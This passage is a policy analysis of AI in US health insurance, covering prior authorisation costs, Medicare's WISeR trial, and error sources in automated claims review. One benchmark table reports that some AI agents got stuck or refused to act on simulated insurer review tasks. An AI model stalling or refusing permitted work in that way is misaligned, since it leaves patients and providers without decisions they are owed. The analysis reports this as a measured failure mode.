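For its newest survey, from December 2025, the AMA questioned 1,000 practising physicians online, 60% of them specialists. Seventy-four percent of the physicians said denials had increased over the past five years, and six in ten were concerned that AI "may further increase" them.

The AI result measures physicians' concern, so it doesn't show how many have had a request refused by software, and few of them would be able to tell. The AMA's wording has also shifted. Its release on the previous year's survey reported that 61% of physicians were concerned that AI "is increasing" denials. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians’ prior auth burden* described the same 61% as concerned that AI will increase denials or already has. A doctor who has never seen an AI denial but expects some next year could agree with the Becker's version.

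Physicians are better placed to judge whether denials have increased, and they may be right that they have, even though the denial rate has been fairly flat. Medicare Advantage grew from 22 million members in 2019 to 33 million in 2024, with about 1.7 requests per member in both years. At a constant denial rate, doctors' offices would have received 50% more denials in 2024 than in 2019.

Only 24% of the physicians said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials. Insurers could still be keeping their pledge, because they promised only that a medical professional would review denials, and that could be a nurse or a specialist in an unrelated field. Physicians often want a doctor who knows the specialty. Just 16% of those who take part in peer-to-peer calls said the insurer's reviewer often or always had the right qualifications.

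### What insurers would have to disclose

The public data don't show which requests insurers handled with an AI tool. Commenters on the 2024 federal rule asked CMS to make insurers report the software and AI they used for each decision. CMS refused, saying the value didn't justify the extra effort. Researchers can therefore use the data to compare insurers or years, but not to compare requests handled with a tool to similar requests handled without one.

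Changes in which requests need approval obscure those comparisons. Suppose an insurer denies 8 of every 100 requests, then keeps its pledge by no longer requiring approval for 11 that it always granted. It now denies 8 of 89, so its denial rate rises to 9.0% even though it denies no additional requests. Exempting reliable doctors from prior authorisation has the same effect. UnitedHealthcare's home health requests more than quadrupled in a year, partly because it began requiring approval in more cases. If it granted most of them, they would have held down its overall denial rate while nursing home refusals rose sharply.

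A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using AI. That would help, but a yes-or-no marker could mislead. Suppose software approves 60 of 100 requests and sends the other 40 to staff, who deny 10. The insurer could truthfully report no AI denials and a 25% denial rate among human decisions. The figures wouldn't show whether the staff would have denied fewer requests without the software's notes.

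To answer that, insurers would have to release a record for each request, stripped of the patient's identity. It would need to include:

- the service, the diagnosis and the plan's coverage rule;
- the contractor, and the name and version of any tool;
- what the tool recommended and whether the reviewer saw it;
- the decision, the reason for it and the result of any appeal.

The HHS OIG has recommended request-level data with the service and the contractor, though without the tool. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

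Even these records would leave some doubt, because insurers may send harder requests to their tools. An insurer could remove that doubt by randomly choosing which requests its reviewers handle with the tool and which without, under the same coverage rules. It would need about 4,400 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in denials from 12% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level. UnitedHealthcare received about 273,000 skilled nursing requests in 2022, so at that rate it could fill both groups in two weeks. Independent clinicians would then have to read the charts to judge whether any extra denials were correct.

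Insurers may already have some of the evidence. In 2021, before adopting its model, UnitedHealthcare compared denials with and without it. The public knows the direction of the result only because Senate staff obtained the minutes. A rule could make insurers publish such tests, including the number of requests and the size of the change in denials, without any new experiments.

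## Whether AI on both sides lowers or raises total spending

Hospitals and insurers each blame the other's software for higher costs. Some policy researchers think each side's AI can save its buyer money while the two together raise total spending. Hospitals may send more prior authorisation requests if they can draft them in seconds, and insurers may question more of them if checking is just as quick. The opposing argument is that prior authorisation saves far more on care than it costs in paperwork, and that AI can make the paperwork cheaper.

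There is no good national measure of how AI on both sides affects total spending. The closest thing to a public test is WISeR, a trial in traditional Medicare in which private companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states since January 2026. Use of those treatments has fallen there, but it is much harder to tell whether AI has saved money.

### How cheaper reviews can raise the total

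One round of prior authorisation costs the insurer $45 and the provider $25, or $70 together, at the midpoints of the estimates that PHTI cites. If AI halved both costs but the two sides went back and forth 2.5 times on average instead of once, the total would be 2.5 × $35 = $87.50, a quarter more than before. The halving and the 2.5 rounds are illustrative assumptions.

When the cost of each round is halved, total spending rises if the number of rounds more than doubles. Software fees lower that threshold. If they add $5 to each round, the saving disappears at 1.75 rounds.

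The same invented figures show why neither side would give up its tool:

| Situation | Insurer's cost | Provider's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, one round | $45.00 | $25.00 | $70.00 |
| AI on both sides, 2.5 rounds | $56.25 | $31.25 | $87.50 |
| Provider drops its AI, still 2.5 rounds | $56.25 | $62.50 | $118.75 |
| Insurer drops its AI, still 2.5 rounds | $112.50 | $31.25 | $143.75 |

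Both sides would prefer the first row, but a provider that went back to manual work while the insurer's software kept sending questions would double its own costs. Its AI therefore still pays for itself. The sums at stake also give providers a reason to spend on another round. With a $3,000 payment in dispute, a provider gains by spending another $12.50 if that raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point.

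PHTI concludes that AI may have made prior authorisation cheaper for individual organisations but has not reduced its cost to the system. Several people at its January 2026 workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions". The participants run or fund these systems, so their agreement is some evidence. But outsiders can't check their accounts, because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. PHTI also doesn't report how many rounds of messages each request took before and after AI.

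Citing Michelle Mello and colleagues' *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (2026), PHTI also says that insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up individual steps, but that there is no evidence yet of a lower average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. This does not establish whether costs have risen.

Billing follows a similar pattern. Dai and colleagues expect the extra revenue from fuller coding to fade as insurers respond with audits, downcoding and lower base rates. Providers and insurers would then both be paying for software whose effects mostly cancel out. A practice that adopted the software late or never would miss the early gains but still face the lower rates. According to PHTI, hospitals without these tools are more often small, rural or independent.

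This prediction differs from PHTI's warning about premiums. If insurers recover everything they lose to higher codes, payments for care return to their earlier level and the lasting cost is administrative. If they recover only part of it, premiums rise as well. Dai and colleagues make an economic argument but give no data on how much the gains have faded.

### The case that AI saves money

Prior authorisation is meant to reduce spending on care, and comparing only paperwork costs leaves out those savings. PHTI estimates that it reduces medical and drug spending by up to 5%. PHTI relies on an estimate by Milliman, an actuarial firm, of what private plans would pay without prior authorisation, and on *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, a working paper about Medicare drug coverage by Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues. Both sources date from early 2023, before most of the current AI tools.

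A saving of that size would pay for a lot of paperwork. Medicare Advantage plans receive about 1.7 requests per member per year, which would cost $119 at $70 each, or $149 with the 2.5 cheaper rounds of the earlier example. Figures in KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) imply that traditional Medicare spent about $7,000 per person in 2024 on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. Five per cent of that is $350. On these numbers, prior authorisation would cover even the $149 cost if it reduced Part B spending by a little over 2%.

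This is a good argument for prior authorisation but a weaker one for adding AI to it, because plans would get most of the $350 with human reviewers. The gain from AI is only what it adds to the savings on care or cuts from the cost of review. If AI halved the paperwork and added no rounds, it would save about $60 per member. The same change across the nearly 53 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans decided in 2024 would save about $1.9 billion a year. PHTI cites an estimate of $266 billion a year for waste from administrative complexity in American health care, so even this best case would remove less than 1% of it.

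AI could also reduce what prior authorisation saves on care. People at PHTI's workshop worried that software-written arguments for medical necessity would raise approval rates. If prior authorisation then cut spending by 4% instead of 5%, the plan would lose $70 per member, more than the $60 it saved on paperwork. Some of the extra spending would pay for care that patients needed.

Speed is the most convincing benefit. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that announced WISeR, says that some Medicare Advantage plans reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear coverage criteria. Patients with valid requests get treated sooner. But PHTI classes requests for such services as already the cheapest to handle. The most expensive requests combine a clinical disagreement with missing or mismatched records, and software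 often can't identify them until the review is under way. Automating the easy half of requests would therefore save much less than half of the cost.

AI could save more by preventing rounds. In the physical therapy example, a program could tell the doctor during the visit that the insurer would immediately approve 12 sessions, and list the evidence the insurer needs for the other six. Optum Rx and Cleveland Clinic reported 88% fewer appeals in their pilot of such a tool. PHTI calls the existing pilots narrow and notes that the companies reported these results themselves.

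The 2024 federal rule on prior authorisation should make such tools easier to build. From January 2027, Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal marketplace plans must let doctors' software look up approval requirements and receive decisions electronically. The rule standardises how insurers send this information, but each insurer can still define medical necessity for itself. Doctors and insurers can therefore still disagree about a treatment even when a tool sends the right form to the right insurer.

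### Appeals that patients write with AI

Patients now have AI too. In the TIME article *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) urges readers to use it against insurers that deny care with AI. Writing an appeal takes time and some knowledge of the plan's rules, and a language model can draft one that cites both the rules and the patient's records.

Few patients currently appeal. PHTI reports that people contest 12% of Medicare Advantage denials and that 82% of those appeals succeed. With about 4.1 million denials in 2024, those rates imply roughly 490,000 appeals and 400,000 reversals. If AI doubled the number of appeals and the additional ones succeeded half as often, insurers would have to reconsider another 490,000 cases and cover about 200,000 more treatments.

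More appeals would raise spending on both reviewers and care. If the denials were wrong, though, patients had previously been paying for treatment themselves or going without it. More appeals could also shorten disputes in the long run. An insurer gains little from a denial it expects to be overturned, so it might approve the request at the start. It might equally buy software to answer the appeals, which would add another round to each dispute.

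### What Medicare is testing with WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model applies to people in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS announced it in July 2025, started it on 1 January 2026 and plans to run it until the end of 2031. CMS assigned one private technology company to each state and encouraged the companies to use AI and machine learning.

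The trial covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse, such as:

- steroid injections into the spine for back pain;
- skin substitutes, which doctors apply to chronic wounds;
- electrical nerve stimulators;
- keyhole surgery for arthritic knees;
- fusion of bones in the neck.

*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) counts 13 services, while other accounts count 41 types, probably because they divide the same list more finely. CMS excluded emergencies, inpatient-only services, and any service where delay would put patients at substantial risk. It has also put off two procedures it first planned to include, deep brain stimulation and an operation for a narrowed spinal canal. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* quotes the agency's reason, to allow time for "operational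 readiness".

KFF found that about 207,500 people in traditional Medicare in the six states received one of the services in 2024. That is around 3% of the about 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare there, though critics often give the larger figure as the number affected.

A doctor can send a prior authorisation request to the company, send it through the contractor that normally pays Medicare's claims in the region, or treat the patient without making a request. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes what happens in each case. If the company approves a request, Medicare will generally pay the claim. If the company refuses and the doctor goes ahead anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal. If the doctor never made a request, the company reviews the patient's records before Medicare pays. Prior authorisation is therefore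 only formally optional, because a provider who skips it faces the same review after spending money on the treatment.

CMS says the trial leaves coverage rules unchanged, and supporters see it as overdue enforcement of those rules. Brian Blase of the Paragon Health Institute, a former White House adviser, defends it in *A WISeR Way to Reduce Medicare Waste*. CMS has cited an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is waste. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor earns as much for a useless injection as for a useful one. A review before treatment can spare the patient both the useless procedure and the bill.

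### How the companies earn their money

Medicare normally pays its claims contractors the cost of their reviews. Under WISeR, the companies instead receive a share of the spending they avert, and nothing for approved requests. To calculate the payment for a refused request, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts with the average amount Medicare pays for the service in that region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality.

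A company's share of the savings can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, so one refusal could earn a company up to $3,440. Refusing a hypothetical $300 injection could earn it at most $60, little more than an insurer typically spends on one review. Companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to refuse expensive treatments.

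CMS argues that its safeguards remove this temptation:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and ask to speak to a clinician each time. The company bears its own costs for every round.
- The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service.
- It loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. National Law Review adds that it also earns nothing if the doctor resubmits and wins approval within 120 days.
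- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

CMS has also said it may exempt doctors whose requests are nearly always approved. That would reduce those doctors' paperwork and let the companies concentrate on the rest.

These rules make a wrong refusal risky only if somebody contests it or an auditor finds it. Even if nine out of ten refusals of a nerve stimulator were later overturned, the company would still average up to $344 per refusal, several times the cost of another review. According to EFF, the penalty for low quality scores under CMS's reporting guide for the companies is only a 5% to 10% cut in payments, which would reduce the $3,440 to $3,096 at worst. Removal from the trial is a much bigger threat, if the companies believe that CMS will carry it out.

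A Medicare Advantage insurer has an even stronger incentive to refuse in one respect, because it keeps the whole saving. But its members can switch plans if they dislike its decisions. A patient in Ohio can't choose a different WISeR company without moving to another state or leaving traditional Medicare.

### Denials, delays and missing letters

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial. The roughly 1,000 pages it published in September include a status report from 30 March with decisions by two of the companies. Together they refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved.

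That is a high refusal rate for Virtix, well above the 22.9% that traditional Medicare denied under its older prior authorisation rules in 2024. The 20,000 is harder to interpret. It is large compared with the 207,500 patients who used these services in all six states over a full year, but one patient may need several injections, and a doctor may resubmit a request and be refused again. Neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong.

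Approvals in Ohio are also poor evidence about AI, because a high approval rate there in early 2026 would reflect unfinished software. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for that state, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, because CMS had refused to delay the start.

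EFF obtained a second batch of records in October, including letters CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports what CMS found and how the companies replied.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
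| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request in the September records waited 83 days. The state hospital association surveyed 16 Washington hospitals in April and found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork, a cost that won't appear in Medicare's accounts.

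The approval process also delayed care for some patients. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. When he arrived in February, his clinic told him he needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later. A provider in Ohio wrote of patients "crying in pain" while they waited for decisions. The Seattle Times interviewed patients in Washington, including one who needed more than two months to overturn a wrong denial, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

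These accounts are good evidence of a badly managed launch but weaker evidence about the AI. A missing letter or a broken portal would delay care whether a person or an AI made the decision. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish that anybody lost necessary care. EFF says that little is known about how the companies' algorithms work or what data they were trained on, and it had asked CMS for any tests of accuracy or bias. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue that the second batch of records strengthens the case for legal limits on automated decisions by government.

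CMS acted on some of the problems. In February it demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payment. It later ordered a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) calls the Virtix order an early test of the agency's ability to supervise these companies.

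### The fall in treatment

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first outside estimate of the trial's effect in October 2026. Their study, summarised in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), compared health records in the six states with records from the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. Patients in the trial states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than national trends would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of services outside the trial did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is unlikely to explain the drop.

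Levin-Scherz also notes that the data include patients outside Medicare, who don't need WISeR approval, so the effect on people in the trial is probably larger than 15%. If they had been receiving half of the injections and nobody else's care changed, their use would have fallen by 30%.

It is less clear how much of the fall will last. It was greatest in the first three months, when letters were missing and portals weren't working, and shrank in the next three. Some patients may have had their treatment later. Others may have had it earlier, since doctors knew the start date and could have moved January appointments to December. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and asks whether the extra work is worth "relatively little change in who gets care".

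Doctors may also have stopped offering the injections because asking for approval was too much trouble. If use fell in Ohio while Innovaccer was approving every request, refusals can't have been the cause there. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

### The trial's present status

WISeR was still running in early December 2026, although it has opponents in both parties. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the trial to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In June, Democrats asked CMS for more data on the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

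GAO's decision let senators use a special procedure to try to repeal the trial. They failed in July, 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had voted in June to cut off the trial's funding, but that bill stalled. The government's temporary spending law expires on 11 December, so Congress could use its replacement to end the trial. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

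CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. Its internal plan from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Delays like those in early 2026 would be much more dangerous for patients who need these services than for most people awaiting a back injection.

### Whether WISeR can show net savings

A rough calculation suggests that Medicare could save money on the trial. Leaving out skin substitutes, the targeted services cost traditional Medicare about $2.0 billion nationally in 2024. About a fifth of the patients live in the six states, so those states would account for around $390 million. If that spending fell by 15%, Medicare would save $59 million a year, or at least $47 million after paying the companies up to 20% of the savings. At $30 per request, providers would have to file nearly 1.6 million requests a year,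 more than seven per patient, before their paperwork cost $47 million.

This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the fall persists and that patients get no other treatment instead. A patient who is refused an injection may take painkillers for longer or have an operation, and Medicare would pay for those too. The formula for the companies' pay leaves out these costs. It counts refused requests and denied claims, so it also leaves out treatments that doctors neither requested nor gave. The savings that CMS credits to the companies therefore can't serve as an estimate of what the trial saved.

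Skin substitutes make it harder to tell how WISeR itself affects spending. In 2024, they made up 83% of spending on the services WISeR targets, at an average price of $1,470 per square centimetre. Medicare cut the price to about $127 nationwide on the day WISeR began, and CMS expects this change alone to reduce spending on the products by nearly 90%.

Comparing trial states with other states doesn't fully solve the problem, because their spending started at different levels. Oklahoma spent $674 per person on skin substitutes in 2024, compared with $310 nationally. A 90% price cut would save $607 per person in Oklahoma and $279 nationally, so a simple comparison would credit WISeR with $328 per person in savings that came from the price cut. Ohio spent $143, so the same method would make the trial look like a failure there. Evaluators can avoid this by counting treatments instead of dollars,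 or by valuing treatments at the same price in every year.

CMS didn't choose the states at random, but KFF reports that it considered how easily each could be compared with states under the same claims contractor. CMS has signed contracts for an evaluation. If the evaluators choose comparison states carefully, six years of claims should give a reasonable estimate of the trial's effect on Medicare spending. To estimate net savings for the country, they would also need to count providers' staff time, patients' costs and any harm from missed or delayed care, most of which never appears in claims.

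Even a good estimate wouldn't show what AI contributed, because the trial introduced prior authorisation, AI review and pay based on refusals in the same states on the same day. If spending falls, human reviewers might have achieved the same result, and if wrongful refusals rise, the payment formula might be the cause. CMS could separate these effects by having its ordinary contractors run the same approvals without AI in a few other states, and by paying some of the AI companies a flat fee per review.

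## How automated claims review makes errors

Denial rates and spending totals don't show which decisions were wrong. An automated tool can contribute to denying care the plan should cover or paying for care it shouldn't. Internal documents and lawsuits describe some tools insurers have used, but they rarely include error rates. Researchers have measured error rates for language models, though mostly on invented cases and with models that insurers may not use.

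### A forecast used as a limit

The nH Predict program from naviHealth forecasts the care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, according to a November 2023 lawsuit described in Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

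The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a naviHealth forecast for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. Based on the experience of "similar patients", it projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

A forecast like this can be right on average and still produce wrong denials. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 31 days of care. The average is 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of the ten lose a total of 27 days of necessary care. A better model would group patients whose needs are more alike, but some would still need more than their group's average.

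The limit can also lower later forecasts. If the database records those ten stays at the length the insurer paid for, their average falls to 13.9 days, and the next similar patient gets a shorter limit. It is unclear whether naviHealth's database has this problem.

The companies say nobody uses the forecast as a limit. Optum, naviHealth's parent, told Payerchin that the tool helps families and providers plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". The forecast does no harm if reviewers treat it that way, but the subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals required them to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely. The 2019 forecast doesn't prove this central allegation, because a reviewer could have reached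 the same decision from the patient's chart.

The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is a poor measure of the algorithm's accuracy. It is the share of appeals that patients won, and according to the suit, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases. The figure can also miss errors. Gene Lokken, one of the two men whose estates brought the suit, lost several appeals, so his case would be counted as a correct decision even if UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage too early.

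### Matching codes without reading the record

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, was a much simpler system. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the conditions for which it would accept each one. If the diagnosis on a claim didn't match, the program marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

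The system was already more than a decade old and used a fixed list, which needs no machine learning. Its main effect was to make small claims worth contesting for Cigna. Former executives said that processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously paid many small claims.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost $3.6 million, more than the savings.

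Code matching goes wrong when the reason for a test isn't in the codes. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because of his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, a requirement nobody could meet on a first test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

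Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, however. The number of denials and the seconds per case come from Cigna's own records. It is not known how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, says it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

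### Downcoding without the medical record

Errors from downcoding are less visible because the insurer still pays part of the claim. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet presenting the hospitals' case on coding, says that some insurers use automated edits to cut payment for higher-level care without reading the medical record. It says these insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal, but gives no reversal rate.

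An insurer can choose which claims to cut by comparing each doctor with others in the same specialty, but this can penalize unusual billing that is correct and miss errors in billing that looks typical. Suppose the average doctor bills 45 of every 100 visits at level 4, and the insurer lowers every level 4 claim from any doctor who bills more than 60 at that level. One doctor treats many frail patients and correctly bills 70. Another bills 45, but only 30 of those visits qualify. For every 100 visits, the insurer underpays the first doctor for 70 and overpays the second for 15.

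The claim alone can't settle the question. In the earlier example of a patient with a cough and high blood pressure, the claim may list both conditions without showing that the doctor changed a drug. But reading the chart would cost an insurer more than the tens of dollars at stake in each such claim. The insurer could instead read a random sample of charts from a doctor whose billing is unusual before cutting any payments.

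### How small errors add up

Language models can read the record, so they could avoid some of these mistakes. But a coverage decision may depend on many separate judgements, and one error can change the result.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six models on 3,780 invented insurance claims based on real claim materials. The models correctly judged whether the insurer should pay for 65% to 74% of the 638 medical claims. All six did worse on these than on car, property or critical illness claims.

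The best model judged individual rules, such as whether an exclusion applied, correctly 95.5% of the time, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. The gap is mostly due to the number of rules in each claim, which averaged 23. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 23 right would be about 35% (0.955²³).

On a sample of claims, four human claims experts got 94.0% of individual rules right, slightly fewer than the model, but they got every rule right in 92.5% of claims and the payment decision right in 96.8%. Their mistakes were concentrated in a few claims, while the model's were spread across most of them. This spread also makes the model's mistakes harder to find by checking payment decisions. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of all claims had the correct payment decision but at least one rule wrong.

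In *χ-Bench*, a harder test, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that operate software by themselves) 25 simulated requests to an insurer. Each agent had to check the plan's policy, take the request through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of its attempts correctly.

That doesn't mean it wrongly decided the other 58.7%. The scoring was all or nothing, so an agent failed if it reached the right decision but skipped a required step. Across the whole benchmark, which also covered hospitals' requests and care for patients at home, the team classified 5,886 failed attempts:

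| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or procedural judgement | 35.4% |
| Required final step never taken | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, got stuck or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Failure to follow the policy, mostly by misreading it | 13.2% |
| Wrong use of the software | 10.7% |
| Invented information | 0.8% |

The remaining 1% were faults in the test system. The agents drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence far more often than they invented facts. GPT-5.5 completed 32.0% of the insurer's cases when it took them one at a time, but 2.7% when it had to clear all 25 in one session.

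Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are a better guide to the types of error than to current error rates. Scores also vary greatly between models. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 real patients, and their accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 94.8%. An insurer that runs a small model to save money may get much lower accuracy than the best published results.

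### When the record leaves something out

Medical records are often incomplete, and a careful reviewer would ask for the missing information. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models would do the same. They gave six models 222 invented cases and South Korea's official coverage rules for three cancers. The patient qualified in a third of the cases and didn't in another third, and the remaining third lacked the facts needed to decide.

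For example, the rules cover the drug topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer only as a second-line treatment. If the case doesn't state whether the patient has had earlier treatment, the right answer is "undeterminable".

Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7% across the six models. They recognised only 45% to 70% of the cases that could not be decided from the information given, and called most of the rest eligible. Of their 235 errors, 196 came from filling in missing facts. On this evidence, missing information leads to wrong payments more often than wrong denials. An insurer's tool could instead wrongly deny claims if it is instructed to refuse anything without proof.

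When a claim lacks clinical detail, a model may also base its decision on something irrelevant. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, an older model, to act as an insurer's reviewer and choose between a complex tissue transplant and a cheaper skin graft to rebuild the tongue after cancer surgery. They gave it too little clinical detail to prefer either, and varied the patient's background. GPT-4o approved the transplant for 73% of 30-year-old Asian men and 30% of 30-year-old Black men with the same cancer.

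When the team added details of the tumour and stated that the transplant should work better, approval rose to 99% or 100% for every combination of age, sex and race, but reached only 60% for people who used illegal drugs. More clinical detail removed most of the bias in this test, but the added statement nearly supplied the answer, and real requests may be less clear.

### The wrong policy

A model can read the record correctly and still apply the wrong rules. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts for training and testing models on coverage questions, gives the example of a denial that a reviewer would overturn under Medicare's rules but uphold under New York Medicaid's. If the input doesn't state the type of insurance, the question of whether to overturn the denial has no correct answer. The answer can also depend on the contract, the state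 and the date.

Policies also go out of date. A tool that still used a Medicare Advantage plan's stricter criteria from before the January 2024 rules would deny some nursing home stays that the plan must now cover, even if it read every chart correctly.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found a similar weakness in letters drafted for doctors. Three models wrote letters for 45 scenarios without inventing any clinical facts. The best did better than GPT-4o mainly because its letters addressed a particular insurer's likely reasons for refusing. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's success rate on the insurer's cases fell from 32.0% to 17.3% when the team removed the handbook of procedures. Both results suggest that an insurer can reduce these errors by giving the model the current policy for the patient's plan, though Seo and colleagues supplied the official rules and still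 found many mistakes.

### Training on past decisions

The easiest answers for developers to train a predictive model on are the insurer's own past decisions, and some of those were wrong.

CVS trained the approval model described earlier on its decisions from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on requests from the following seven months. According to the subcommittee, CVS counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that staff thought the model should have denied. CVS therefore treated its staff's judgment as correct in every case.

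Suppose staff denied 100 of 1,000 past requests, 30 of them wrongly. A model that copies every decision makes no mistakes by CVS's measure, although it holds back 30 requests that should have been approved automatically. A better model that approved those 30 would be counted as making 30 mistakes. If CVS then adjusted that model to reduce the count, it would make the model worse.

UnitedHealthcare's automatic approval model could repeat old decisions because it was based partly on each service's current denial rate. If staff had been too strict about a service, the model would approve fewer requests for it and send more back to the same staff.

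Insurers could correct some of these labels with the results of appeals, but only for patients who appealed. In late 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal. An email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee pointed out that such a model might help patients likely to appeal but miss other wrong denials. If a patient was too ill to appeal, a wrong denial would look correct in the training data.

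### False entries from the provider's AI

An insurer's tool also depends on what the hospital or doctor sends, and AI now writes part of that too. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts the error rate of modern ambient scribes at about 1% to 3%, though studies define errors differently. Scribes have recorded examinations that never took place and diagnoses the patient didn't have, and have left out symptoms the patient mentioned.

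An invented examination can make an unjustified request look valid. Omissions can lead an insurer to deny justified care. If a patient tells the doctor that six weeks of physical therapy didn't help and the scribe leaves this out, an insurer's tool may read the note correctly and still refuse a scan because the note doesn't show that the patient tried therapy first. Topaz and colleagues also cite evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients than for white ones, so these omissions may not affect all patients equally.

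Checking one part of the record against another won't always reveal an error. In the earlier example of the mother whose diluted blood sample led to a false anaemia code, the code matches the laboratory result, so an automated check would pass it.
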